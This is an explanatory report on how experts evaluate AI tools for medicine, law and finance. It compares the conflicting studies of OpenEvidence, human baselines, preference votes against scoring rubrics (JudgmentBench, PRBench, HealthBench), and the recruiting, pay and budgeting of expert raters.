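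Organisers are often not allowed to use the most realistic questions, in medicine because of patient privacy. Even with the name deleted, an unusual disease combined with an age and a town can identify someone, and removing such details may change the right answer. For example, the right dose of a drug can depend on the patient's kidney function. A hospital can keep the details if it runs the evaluation on its own approved systems, but then outsiders can't inspect the questions.

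Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. Showing a client's question to outside raters can forfeit that protection, and the decision to waive it belongs to the client, not the lawyer. Organisers therefore tend to ask lawyers for representative questions instead of real ones. Similarly, a banker who sent the terms of an unannounced merger to raters at other banks would break a confidentiality agreement and might spread inside information. Old deals with public documents are safer to use, although models may have been trained on those documents. GDPval leaves out tasks that need personal data or proprietary software, which excludes much of an analyst's work on a bank's own systems.

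Laws differ between jurisdictions, so a legal AI's results in one may not apply in another. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research tools by an evaluation company, used only questions about US law. Fourteen of them involved more than one jurisdiction, and scores on those were 14 points lower on average. The problem is milder in medicine, where approved drugs and treatment guidelines differ between countries.

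Answers also go out of date. One Vals question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer was three, as of March 2025, with a note that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. Vals AI collected the responses during the first three weeks of July, by which time ChatGPT's answer of two was defensible.

### Why two studies of OpenEvidence disagreed

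The first of the two studies came from researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. It found that general-purpose models outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of a widely used clinical reference work. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used no human raters. It took 500 exam-style questions from a benchmark called MedQA and 500 from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with scoring criteria written by physicians. GPT-5 scored 96.2% on MedQA and 97.0% on HealthBench, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and 74.3%. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers.

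Peer reviewers objected that general models might have seen the benchmark answers in training. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the team responded by adding 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Three doctors from a panel of 12 rated each answer without knowing its source, and the general models again did better.

Feng and colleagues found the reverse within weeks. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty and judge which was better on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +24.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 30.8), compared with −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures, most of all on source quality (+38.8).

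These scores are relative, so they could come from four excellent systems or four dangerous ones. Many of the differences were also small. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, and the physicians rated the remaining 40% about equal. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers rated "much better" as wins, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

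| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that doctors judged | 100, from an organisation's internal ChatGPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Scoring method | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale with a rubric | Two answers side by side, on five measures |
| Specialty matching | None known | Raters matched to questions |
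| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence's role | None; it disputes the study | Supplied questions, helped plan data collection, ran the survey, paid raters |
| Published material | Rubric and sample questions | All questions, answers and ratings |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

The first row suggests that each study's winner may have won because it was tested on the kind of work doctors already give it. Models like ChatGPT did better on questions from ChatGPT users, and OpenEvidence did better on questions from OpenEvidence users. Doctors may well choose the tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, a physician and researcher whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses on OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

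That can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored lowest of the five systems on these questions when GPT-4.1 marked the answers against written criteria. But it came first, with an accuracy win difference of +14.1, when physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions for Feng and colleagues. The different judges and scoring methods probably account for some of this reversal. Changes in the products may also have contributed, since the first team used OpenEvidence in September 2025 and the second in June 2026.

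Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. It wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, its accuracy win difference was about zero (+2.1, with a wide interval). Length doesn't account for OpenEvidence's lead, because it still had +17.2 when its answer was shorter. Physicians with OpenEvidence accounts gave it +33.8 on accuracy and those without gave it +22.6, so familiarity may have helped but doesn't account for the lead either.

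Both studies also involve commercial interests. No Real-POCQi author works for OpenEvidence, and the statistician analysed the votes without knowing which system was which. But the company ran the survey, and nobody outside it can fully check how it drew the sample. OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the other study, alleging that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stands by the results and made the required disclosures. In the 2025 preprint, Oermann had disclosed consulting for Google, which makes Gemini.

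Some of the competing explanations can be tested now. Since the Real-POCQi answers are public, another team could show them to doctors one at a time and have them apply the *Nature Medicine* rubric. It could also assign half of the answers to doctors from the wrong specialty. If OpenEvidence's lead disappeared in one of these groups, that would identify a cause. Testing the effect of the questions is harder because the other team has released only samples of its 100 questions. UpToDate's makers also called the sample "non-reproducible". An independent group could test the sponsor's influence by repeating the survey with its own recruits. The effect of product updates probably can no longer be tested, because OpenEvidence has no version numbers and Feng and colleagues could record only the date.

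A hospital choosing a tool in the meantime should sample its own doctors' questions, including the ones they currently take to a different product.

### Putting professionals among the competitors

Neither study included an answer written by a doctor, so neither has a human baseline. Absolute scores can lack one too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company's best model scored 30.7% on Surge AI's document tasks, but the results table has no score for a professional.

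GDPval compares AI work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations across nine sectors of the US economy. The finance occupations include financial analysts, financial managers and personal financial advisers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. One task, described in Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range of jobs*, is for an investment banker to map the competitors in last-mile delivery. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Other members of the same occupation then compare the human's work with an AI's without being told which is which. The blinding is imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

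In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as successes, so the professional beat GPT-5.5 in about 15% of comparisons.

A financial firm should be careful with the 2025 results, which rest on 220 tasks. Each occupation has only five, too few to show much about financial analysis. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. They report no such figure for the professionals' losing work, so it isn't clear whether people make disastrous mistakes more or less often than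 GPT-5 does.

More recent releases have dropped the human comparison. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported Elo-style scores on a variant called GDPval-AA, where the model leads GPT-5.5 by 254 points. It should therefore beat GPT-5.5 in about 81% of decisive comparisons, but the score doesn't show how often it would beat a person. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval figure. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran that model on GDPval tasks and noted that it needed 24 turns per task, against 45 for GPT-5.6, which measures efficiency. The latest published share of wins against professionals appears to be for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced more than once.

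In law, Vals AI included a human baseline in its test of research tools. Large law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers. Three legal AI products and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm also answered them, and had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians scored the anonymised answers, weighting accuracy at 50%, the quality of the cited sources at 40% and presentation at 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

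The lawyers did better than that average suggests. They received fewer zeros than the AI products, though some of the products' zeros came from technical faults. A zero for accuracy meant a wrong answer or no answer. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks mainly because their short answers left out points that the reference answers contained. The lawyers scored 100% on a question about unlicensed brokers in California. They saw that it concerned securities, while AI products either took it for a question about real estate or missed the right provisions. A firm worried about confident wrong answers might reasonably prefer the lawyers despite their lower average.

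Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the report covers only the four products whose makers were willing to have the results published. The vendors that had signed up for legal research in Vals AI's earlier study chose not to take part in this one. Vals AI also has a commercial relationship with at least one of the participants.

Salinas and colleagues compared AI answers with professors' answers more directly. Sixteen contract-law professors from 14 US law schools supplied typical student questions, and the researchers picked 40. Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of anonymous answers. For each pair, they chose the answer they would rather give a student and could not declare a tie. The two AI systems won an average of 75.33% of their comparisons with the professors' answers. All sixteen professors preferred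 the AI answers overall.

The conditions favored the AI systems because the researchers told the professors to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer and to do no research. Those limits resemble a student's question after class more than a lawyer's advice to a client. The researchers also told the models to match the length of the professors' sample answers, which removed the common advantage of writing more. Longer answers still tended to win, but length and style together explained only part of the AI systems' lead.

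The baseline also has to fit the decision. If a tool will replace a quick opinion in a corridor, the human should be tested with three minutes and no books. If it will replace a research memo, the lawyer should have a library and two weeks. Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians now use AI at work, so a hospital may need to compare a new tool with doctors who already use AI.

Salinas and colleagues also measured something closer to a failure rate by letting judges flag any answer as harmful to a student's learning. Judges flagged 3.53% of the AI answers and 12.06% of the professors', with individual professors ranging from 1.00% for the best to 39.75% for the worst. A law school that replaced its average professor's quick answers with Gemini's would expect fewer harmful ones, but if it replaced its best professor's, it would probably get more.

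## Choosing between preference votes and scoring rubrics

After choosing the questions and systems, an organiser has to decide whether the experts will cast preference votes or mark each answer against a rubric. When one pool of lawyers tried both methods on the same tasks in 2026, votes were much better at identifying the answers meant to be best, but a good part of that advantage was associated with answer length. Rubrics are still better for finding out what is wrong with an answer, though neither method gives a failure rate unless someone first defines what counts as a failure.

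### What each method records and loses

A vote can reflect everything the expert noticed, including qualities that are hard to list, such as how persuasive a brief is. But it records only a single choice. If a pharmacist votes against an answer, the data don't show whether the dose was wrong or the layout was poor. As de la Roche points out, a system that wins its comparisons narrowly also gets the same Elo-style score as one that wins just as often by a wide margin.

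A rubric score comes with reasons that other people can check. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese legal benchmark with 850 questions, describes an answer about a couple who divorced for housing reasons, kept living together and then had lottery winnings to divide. A grader without a rubric gave the answer 76.5 points out of 80, but with a rubric it scored 49. The conclusion earned full marks, but the answer didn't explain why the couple had divorced or cite the article on dividing jointly owned property. Shi and colleagues chose this example to promote rubrics, so it doesn't show how often graders without rubrics miss such gaps.

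Written criteria help most when an answer's flaw is an omission. In some of the benchmark's tasks, the client leaves out a decisive fact, and the rubric gives points for asking about it. A voter who doesn't notice the missing fact may well prefer a fluent answer that never asks.

A rubric covers only what its author foresaw. If a rubric for a drug question lists five dangerous combinations, an answer that recommends a sixth loses no points. Criteria can also be too vague. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the grader to decide what is appropriate. According to the paper, graders interpret such criteria inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression. The resulting score is much like a preference vote but looks more objective.

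### How rubric benchmarks score answers

The best-known medical example is HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark on which OpenEvidence came last when an AI judged the answers and first when doctors did. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation, *HealthBench*, lists 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, which medical experts wrote separately for each conversation. Each criterion has a point value, and an answer can lose points for undesirable content. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

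Adding up rubric points lets strengths make up for serious errors. Suppose a rubric for a question about an appeal gives 10 points for the right deadline, 6 for naming the right court and 4 for explaining how to ask for more time. An answer that gives only the right deadline scores 10 out of 20. An answer that gets the deadline wrong and everything else right also scores 10, although a client who relied on it could lose the right to appeal. A score of 50% is therefore the share of available points earned, and it doesn't show how many answers failed or were safe to use.

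Some newer benchmarks require an answer to meet a minimum standard. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 2,500 cases, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on electronic health records, is much stricter, requiring an agent to pass all of the roughly seven checkpoints in each case. Together, the ten leading models in *InclusionMed* (2026), a medical AI index that includes PhysicianBench, passed about 86% of the checkpoints. If the failures were randomly distributed, only about 38% of cases would have none.

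HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. *InclusionMed* dropped it for this reason after a trial with eight models and used a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI created the benchmark and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models, so it is useful that others have also run the benchmark.

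Unlike votes, the rubric scores in *InclusionMed* show how models perform in each category. Across the ten leading models, the median score was 69.1 for patient communication but 48.8 for safety and ethics and 47.0 for medical calculation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth in the overall index, with scores of 61.4 for communication and only 21.0 for safety and ethics. Clinicians voting after a quick read would probably notice the good communication first.

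*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public rubric benchmark in law and finance, with 500 legal and 600 financial tasks. A group of 182 professionals wrote its 19,356 criteria. For each criterion, the writer picked one of six severity levels, then a weight within that level. The weights run from +10, for something an adequate answer must contain, to −10, for an error that makes an answer invalid, harmful or unethical. A second expert reviewed each task, and independent experts who later checked the rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

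Akyürek and colleagues prefer rubrics to arenas, whose scores they consider noisy, subjective and lacking in expert grounding. The lack of expert grounding isn't a problem when the voters are verified professionals. But their rubrics showed that models often reached the right conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning, which votes would have hidden. A lawyer who has to defend such a conclusion in court would need to redo the reasoning.

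On the current PRBench leaderboard for law, Scale Labs lists Muse Spark 1.3 first with 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 58.8. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 43.1, below the 49.0 of the much older GPT-5. OpenAI's models probably haven't become worse at law. The rubrics, or the AI judge that applies them, may reward a style of answer that the newer models no longer use. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because in 2025 some models wrote nearly twice as much as the leaders without matching their scores. The finance results in the original paper are from November 2025, when the best model scored 0.51 on all the tasks and 0.39 on the hardest half.

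All these figures are averages. The severity levels would also let evaluators calculate a more useful figure, the share of answers with at least one critically harmful error, which is close to a failure rate.

### JudgmentBench: the same lawyers using both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Stanford, Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI, is the most direct comparison of votes and rubrics. It used 30 tasks from a private set that Harvey had compiled in 2024. Sixteen concerned transactions, such as revising an indemnification clause, and fourteen concerned litigation, such as planning objections to a subpoena. One group of legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, and another group had reviewed the rubrics.

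To compare the methods, the team needed to know which answers were better without relying on either method. It therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 write every answer, with instructions to make it "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level for each task, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

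The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and 40 came through Snorkel. On each task, a lawyer was given three answers, one from each level, and either scored them with the rubric or voted on each of the three possible pairs. The lawyers switched methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 votes, and a vote took less than half as long as a rubric score.

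| Measure | Votes | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs of quality levels in the intended order, after pooling | 91% | 57% |
| Win rate: how often one lawyer's judgement favoured the answer from the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the answers came out in the intended order, 0 means their order was unrelated to it, and −1 means it was reversed. With three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.9 could therefore mean that 24 of the 30 tasks came out in the right order and six had one such swap. The rubrics' 0.150 is not much better than the average of 0 expected from random ordering.

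The gap in win rates is 0.127 (95% interval 0.067 to 0.186), far smaller than the gap of 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) in rank correlations, because the votes are pooled. Each pair of levels on each task received about 17 votes. If each vote independently has a 66.9% chance of favouring the better answer, a majority of 17 will favour it about 93% of the time. Pooling makes the verdict more reliable than a single vote as long as the errors are independent and each vote is more likely to be right than wrong.

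Pooling improved the rubric scores much less, although each average also combined about 17 scores. Pooling cancels out individual lawyers' mistakes, but all the lawyers used the same criteria. If those criteria don't distinguish a good answer from an excellent one, adding more lawyers won't correct that.

Organisers should therefore use the figure that matches the number of votes they plan to collect on each comparison. For a benchmark that will collect many, that figure is 0.908. For a firm that asks one partner to choose between two drafts, it is 0.669, which means that about one vote in three was wrong.

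The rubrics performed poorly because their criteria often failed to separate answers of different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared such answers on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Most of the criteria in a sample of five rubrics concerned completeness, and the same strong model had written all the answers, so even the intermediate ones often contained the required points. Some rubrics were also very short, including one with only two criteria for separating three levels of quality. Better rubrics might well have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubric scoring in general.

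### Whether the votes measured quality or length

The better answers were also longer, and the typical excellent answer was twice as long as the intermediate one. In the original votes, a lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by reversing which answer was longer. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the intermediate one to be longer by the same margin. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer had about 3,000. Twelve of the lawyers then compared 300 of these pairs, having already judged the original versions. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

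A simple model divides the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the votes' advantage over chance (95% interval roughly 44% to 94%). The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time if both answers were the same length. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the comparison is rough because the second experiment covered only votes, and rubric scores may also depend on length.

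This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer memo can cover more exceptions, and a model told to triple its word count may add useful analysis. The size of the length gap also mattered little in the original votes, where lawyers favoured the better answer 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. An organiser can reduce the doubt by asking every system for answers of about the same length, as Salinas and colleagues did with their law professors' questions.

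It is also uncertain whether the "excellent" answers were excellent. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. (AI judges, too, recovered the intended order better with votes than with rubrics.) The most senior lawyers, with at least 20 years in practice, voted for the better answer least often, 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this may be chance. But senior lawyers may also value a short memo more, or have a different idea of excellence from the one in the prompt.

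For high-stakes use, the largest gap in the experiment is that nobody planted errors in the answers. The six qualities don't include factual correctness, and the weaker answers weren't designed to miss a deadline or cite an invented case. JudgmentBench therefore shows which method better detects a general difference in polish and depth, but not which would catch a mistake serious enough to lose a case.

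### When experts disagree about quality

When two lawyers in JudgmentBench compared the same levels on the same task, they favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions. Guha argues in *LegalBench2* that much of this kind of disagreement is real, whereas most evaluations treat it as noise to average away. On this view, legal answers are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, and competent lawyers can disagree about which answer is better.

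The LegalBench project page gives the example of two summaries of a ruling on personal jurisdiction, written for a litigator. Both state the holding accurately, but one puts it after two paragraphs of procedural history and leaves out how the court limited its reasoning. The other opens with the holding and explains the limit. A test that checked only whether the holding was correct would pass both. In contracts, a clause can be technically correct but unsuited to how much risk the client will accept, so two lawyers with different clients in mind could reasonably choose different clauses.

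LegalBench2 collects rankings from several lawyers on each task, and its tasks range from litigation and arbitration to civil legal aid. One use Guha proposes is a separate leaderboard for each lawyer, instead of an arena's single ranking. This could help a firm find out whether its litigators and deal lawyers need different tools.

A personal leaderboard also preserves personal mistakes. If a lawyer prefers a clause because they overlooked a defect in it, their leaderboard will favour tools that make the same mistake. Organisers can partly separate preferences from mistakes by showing the same lawyer some pairs again weeks later. A lawyer who keeps making the same choice probably has a real preference, while one who switches was probably guessing. Even a stable preference can rest on an error, so organisers still need to check the facts separately first.

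### Designs that combine votes and scores

An organiser can keep the speed of voting and recover some of the lost detail by asking for a separate vote on each quality for every pair. Feng and colleagues did this with five qualities and found that OpenEvidence's lead was larger on source quality than on accuracy, which a single overall vote would not have shown. The weakness of this method is the halo effect, in which an expert's overall impression influences every rating. If the same system wins on all five qualities, it may be better on all of them, or the physicians may have liked it overall and favoured it on every vote.

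Asking voters to write their reasons avoids suggesting categories to them. Harvey's staff sort its lawyers' reasons into four groups, which they call "preference drivers", and count how often each system wins and loses on each one. In the round published in November 2025, the newest version of Harvey's assistant was the first system that lawyers preferred mainly for its intelligence, meaning its depth and nuance on legal problems. De la Roche took this as confirmation that access to more tools had improved the product's legal work.

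Such labels are useful for deciding what to improve, but they are weaker evidence about safety because they record only what the lawyer noticed and chose to mention. If nobody spots an invented citation, it won't appear in the labels. Harvey's own staff do the labelling, so an independent evaluation should have two people label a sample separately and report how often they agree. Asking for reasons only works if voters must give them. On MedArena, where reasons are optional, fewer than one vote in ten included one.

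The third design adds an absolute judgement to each vote. After choosing between two answers, the expert rates each one separately against a fixed threshold, such as "could cause serious harm if followed", and should be able to mark both as harmful. Salinas and colleagues collected similar harm flags from law professors, and the MOOVE study also collected votes and scores together. This design is the most useful of the three for assurance because the organiser could see from the same data if a system won 60% of its votes but gave harmful answers more often than its competitor.

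### Matching the method to the decision

| Decision | What experts should record |
|---|---|
| Which of two tools to buy when a professional will check every answer | Votes with written reasons, plus harm ratings |
| Which tool suits one team's style of work | Votes from members of that team |
| What a developer should improve next | Rubric scores by category, or labelled reasons |
| Whether an update has made a tool worse | The same rubric on the same questions, before and after |
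| Whether to release a tool or remove human review | A pass or fail for each answer against a written threshold, with the same test for professionals |

For the last decision, an average rubric score is not enough. The organiser should mark certain criteria as essential and fail any answer that misses one, however many points it earns elsewhere. In the appeal example, an answer with the wrong deadline would fail. The form should also have a space for experts to report serious errors that the rubric's author did not foresee, and these errors should count towards the failure rate.

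Votes can still save time before that stage. A hospital with five candidate tools could have its doctors vote on answers to ordinary questions to narrow the field to two, with quick harm ratings to screen out any popular but dangerous tool. Its pharmacists could then check those two tools, answer by answer, on the questions where a mistake would hurt someone.

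## Recruiting experts and budgeting their time

At the rates data-labour firms advertised in 2026, 5,000 votes from lawyers cost about $20,000, which most hospitals and large law firms could afford. Finding enough experts in the right specialty is harder. The cost rises steeply when experts have to read long documents or judge every new version of a model.

### Where the experts come from

Volunteers are the cheapest experts to recruit. MedArena offers its voters only free access to the models, but they cast fewer than five votes each on average. An organiser also can't direct volunteers, so if no kidney specialists turn up, the ranking for kidney questions will rest on votes from people outside that specialty.

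A paid survey lets the organiser choose whom to ask. For the Real-POCQi study, OpenEvidence emailed physicians from a commercial database that covers most licensed US doctors, matching the mix of specialties to that of the questions. It paid those who completed the evaluation. All the ratings were in within six days, but few of the doctors it emailed replied.

Eleven of the 51 lawyers in JudgmentBench, which compares votes with rubrics, took part through their law firms' pro bono programmes. These lawyers are hard to recruit any other way, but they had little time to give. Yang and colleagues value the firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and everyone else's at $125, for a total of $48,500 over 242 hours. Those figures imply that the eleven firm lawyers contributed about 21 hours in total, or less than two hours each, while the 40 lawyers hired through Snorkel AI averaged five and a half.

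A vendor can use its own employees, who are easy to brief and available every month, but they may recognise their employer's product from its style, even without a label. Harvey collects tens of thousands of votes a month, though de la Roche doesn't say who employs the voters. At the speed of the JudgmentBench lawyers, 20,000 votes would take 640 hours, roughly a month's work for four full-time lawyers. Harvey's voters also write a reason for each vote, so they probably need longer.

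Data-labour firms such as Snorkel, Mercor and AfterQuery recruit professionals and sell their time, mainly to AI developers. Mercor's standing advertisement, *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*, describes the process. A lawyer spends about 20 minutes submitting a résumé and being interviewed by an AI. Mercor then checks the lawyer's licence and adds them to a pool. The lawyer may wait months for a suitable project, but a client can start one at short notice. AfterQuery's *Get Paid to Train AI On Your Own Schedule* names Goldman Sachs, Citadel and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis among the places its experts come from.

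This is the most practical route for an organiser who needs, say, 20 employment lawyers by next month. Its main drawback is that the same people help to train the models. A lawyer who wrote training material for one developer may have taught its model to answer the way the lawyer likes, and would then tend to vote for that model. Mercor names the client when it invites people to a project, so its contractors should know which developers they have worked for. An organiser should ask them, and exclude them from comparisons involving those developers' models.

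### What experts earn

Mercor runs similar pools for doctors and bankers, advertised as *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)* and *Investment Banking Expert*. It pays more for some specialists, as its *Oncologists* and *Cardiologist* advertisements show. Mercor separately advertises for senior bankers to write evaluation tasks about large mergers. Other companies compete for the same people, including the training platform Outlier, with *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026), and LinkedIn, with *Financial & Investment Analysis AI Trainer, $120-$140/hour* (2026). The AI developer xAI recruits lawyers directly, in *Corporate Law & Securities Expert* (2026).

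| Profession | Who pays | US dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Mercor | 100–150 |
| Lawyers in JudgmentBench | Snorkel | typically 100–150 |
| Corporate and securities lawyers | xAI | 100–200 |
| Physicians | Mercor | 115–150 |
| Radiologists | Outlier | up to 120 |
| Oncologists | Mercor | 150–200 |
| Cardiologists | Mercor | 180–400 |
| Investment bankers | Mercor | 100–130 |
| Senior investment bankers | Mercor | 90–100 |
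| Investment analysts | LinkedIn | 120–140 |

These figures are what the experts earn, so a client can expect to pay more because the labour firm adds a margin. Much of the advertised work is also harder than voting. Mercor's bankers, for instance, may build a financial model of a company and then write the rubric for marking an AI's attempt at the same task.

The rates are low compared with what some of these people can earn from ordinary work. In April 2026, Expert Radiology's *Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) offered $500 to $900 an hour for reading scans from home, with no fixed shifts. That is at least four times Outlier's maximum. Radiologists who accept $120 may be curious about AI or want occasional work at odd hours, but others may be unable to get the better-paid work. Outlier listed its advertisement under residents and radiology assistants as well as radiologists. Mercor's physician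 pool also accepts doctors in their final year of specialist training. An organiser who wants consultants with ten years' experience has to specify that and probably pay more.

Finance experts are harder to vet because there is no general licence to check. Mercor verifies the licences of doctors and lawyers, but it can only verify the background of bankers. The organiser therefore has to decide who counts as an expert, for example someone who has prepared credit papers at a bank for three years, and ask for proof.

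### Who takes part

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians for the Real-POCQi study. Of these, 214 responded and 149 (1.2% of those contacted) finished. They made 1,156 comparisons of answers to doctors' real questions, or about eight each.

The doctors who reply to such an email are unlikely to be typical. Those with OpenEvidence accounts responded almost twice as often as those without (2.4% against 1.3%). Feng and colleagues knew who had an account, so they compensated by contacting more non-users, and about half of the final panel had accounts. They couldn't do the same for differences that don't appear in a database, such as enthusiasm for AI or having spare time that week. One partial check is to offer a much larger payment to a small random sample of those who ignored the first email. If the new respondents vote like the original ones, the low response rate matters less.

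Each of the other routes tends to attract a particular kind of person. Volunteers on a chatbot site presumably like chatbots. Labour firms attract people with spare hours. Mercor also pays members a bonus of 20% of what the people they refer earn, up to a limit, so its pools may contain groups of former colleagues with similar habits. Recruiting through two routes and comparing the results would show whether the choice of route affects the ranking.

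Dividing the panel by specialty leaves few people in each group. The 149 physicians covered 30 specialties, an average of about five physicians and 39 comparisons per specialty. Four systems make six pairs, so a typical specialty had only six or seven comparisons of any given pair. The study had prepared questions in 36 specialties, but six received no ratings. At the same completion rate, getting 30 doctors from one specialty would mean emailing about 2,400. A subspecialty with 1,000 doctors nationwide would yield about 12.

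Law has the same difficulty. The JudgmentBench lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, and on average they skipped 13% of transactional assignments but only 5% of litigation ones. They most often skipped summarising a credit agreement for a securities filing (22%), which is also among the kinds of work most relevant to finance.

### A budget for 5,000 votes

In de la Roche's example, five lawyers each judge all ten pairs of five systems on 100 tasks, for a total of 5,000 votes. In JudgmentBench, the median vote took 1.92 minutes and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes. At 1.92 minutes per vote, 5,000 votes take 160 hours, or 32 hours per lawyer. That costs $20,000 at $125 an hour and $160,000 at $1,000 an hour.

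The hourly rate matters more than almost anything else in the budget. Yang and colleagues first valued their lawyers' 242 hours at about $242,000, at $1,000 an hour. They now give $48,500, because most of the hours came from lawyers whom Snorkel paid far less. Neither figure is what the study spent. A rate of $1,000 is closer to what a large firm bills its clients than to what the lawyer earns, and the firm loses that money only if the lawyer would otherwise have been doing billable work.

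A budget based on medians will usually be too small, because a few slow judgements add more time than the quick ones save. Multiplying the JudgmentBench medians by the number of judgements gives about 170 hours, but the lawyers recorded 242, which is 42% more. That total excludes 56 records of more than half an hour. One lasted 54 hours, presumably because the lawyer left the page open. Adding the same 42% to a budget for 5,000 votes brings it to about 227 hours, which would cost $28,000 at the lower rate.

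Doctors in the Real-POCQi study took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, about the same as the lawyers, although each comparison involved five ratings. The mean was 291.5 seconds, which probably also includes time when doctors had left the page open. At the median speed, 5,000 comparisons would take 176 hours and cost $20,000 to $26,000 at Mercor's rates for physicians, or up to $71,000 for cardiologists.

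Collecting the same number of votes in finance could cost much more. If a banker needs an hour to compare two valuations of a company, 5,000 votes take 5,000 hours and cost $575,000 at $115 an hour. A finance arena would have to use far fewer comparisons or much shorter tasks.

How experts are paid also affects the quality of their ratings. Experts paid per vote have a reason to hurry, and Feng and colleagues discarded 18 ratings that took less than ten seconds. Paying by the hour removes that incentive but rewards slowness, so it needs a time limit. JudgmentBench asked its lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement.

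### Which pairs to judge

A lawyer takes 1.92 minutes to vote on a pair of answers and 4.73 minutes to score one answer with a rubric. But n systems produce n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so voting on every pair for one task takes 1.92 × n(n − 1)/2 minutes, while scoring every answer takes 4.73 × n. The two times are equal when n is about 5.9, so with six or more systems, voting on every pair takes longer than rubric scoring.

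To save experts' time, the organiser can ask them to judge only some of the pairs of systems. For example, the organiser can arrange the systems in a ring and have experts compare each one with its two neighbours. The number of votes per task then equals the number of systems.

| Systems | Minutes for every pair | Minutes for a ring | Minutes for rubric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
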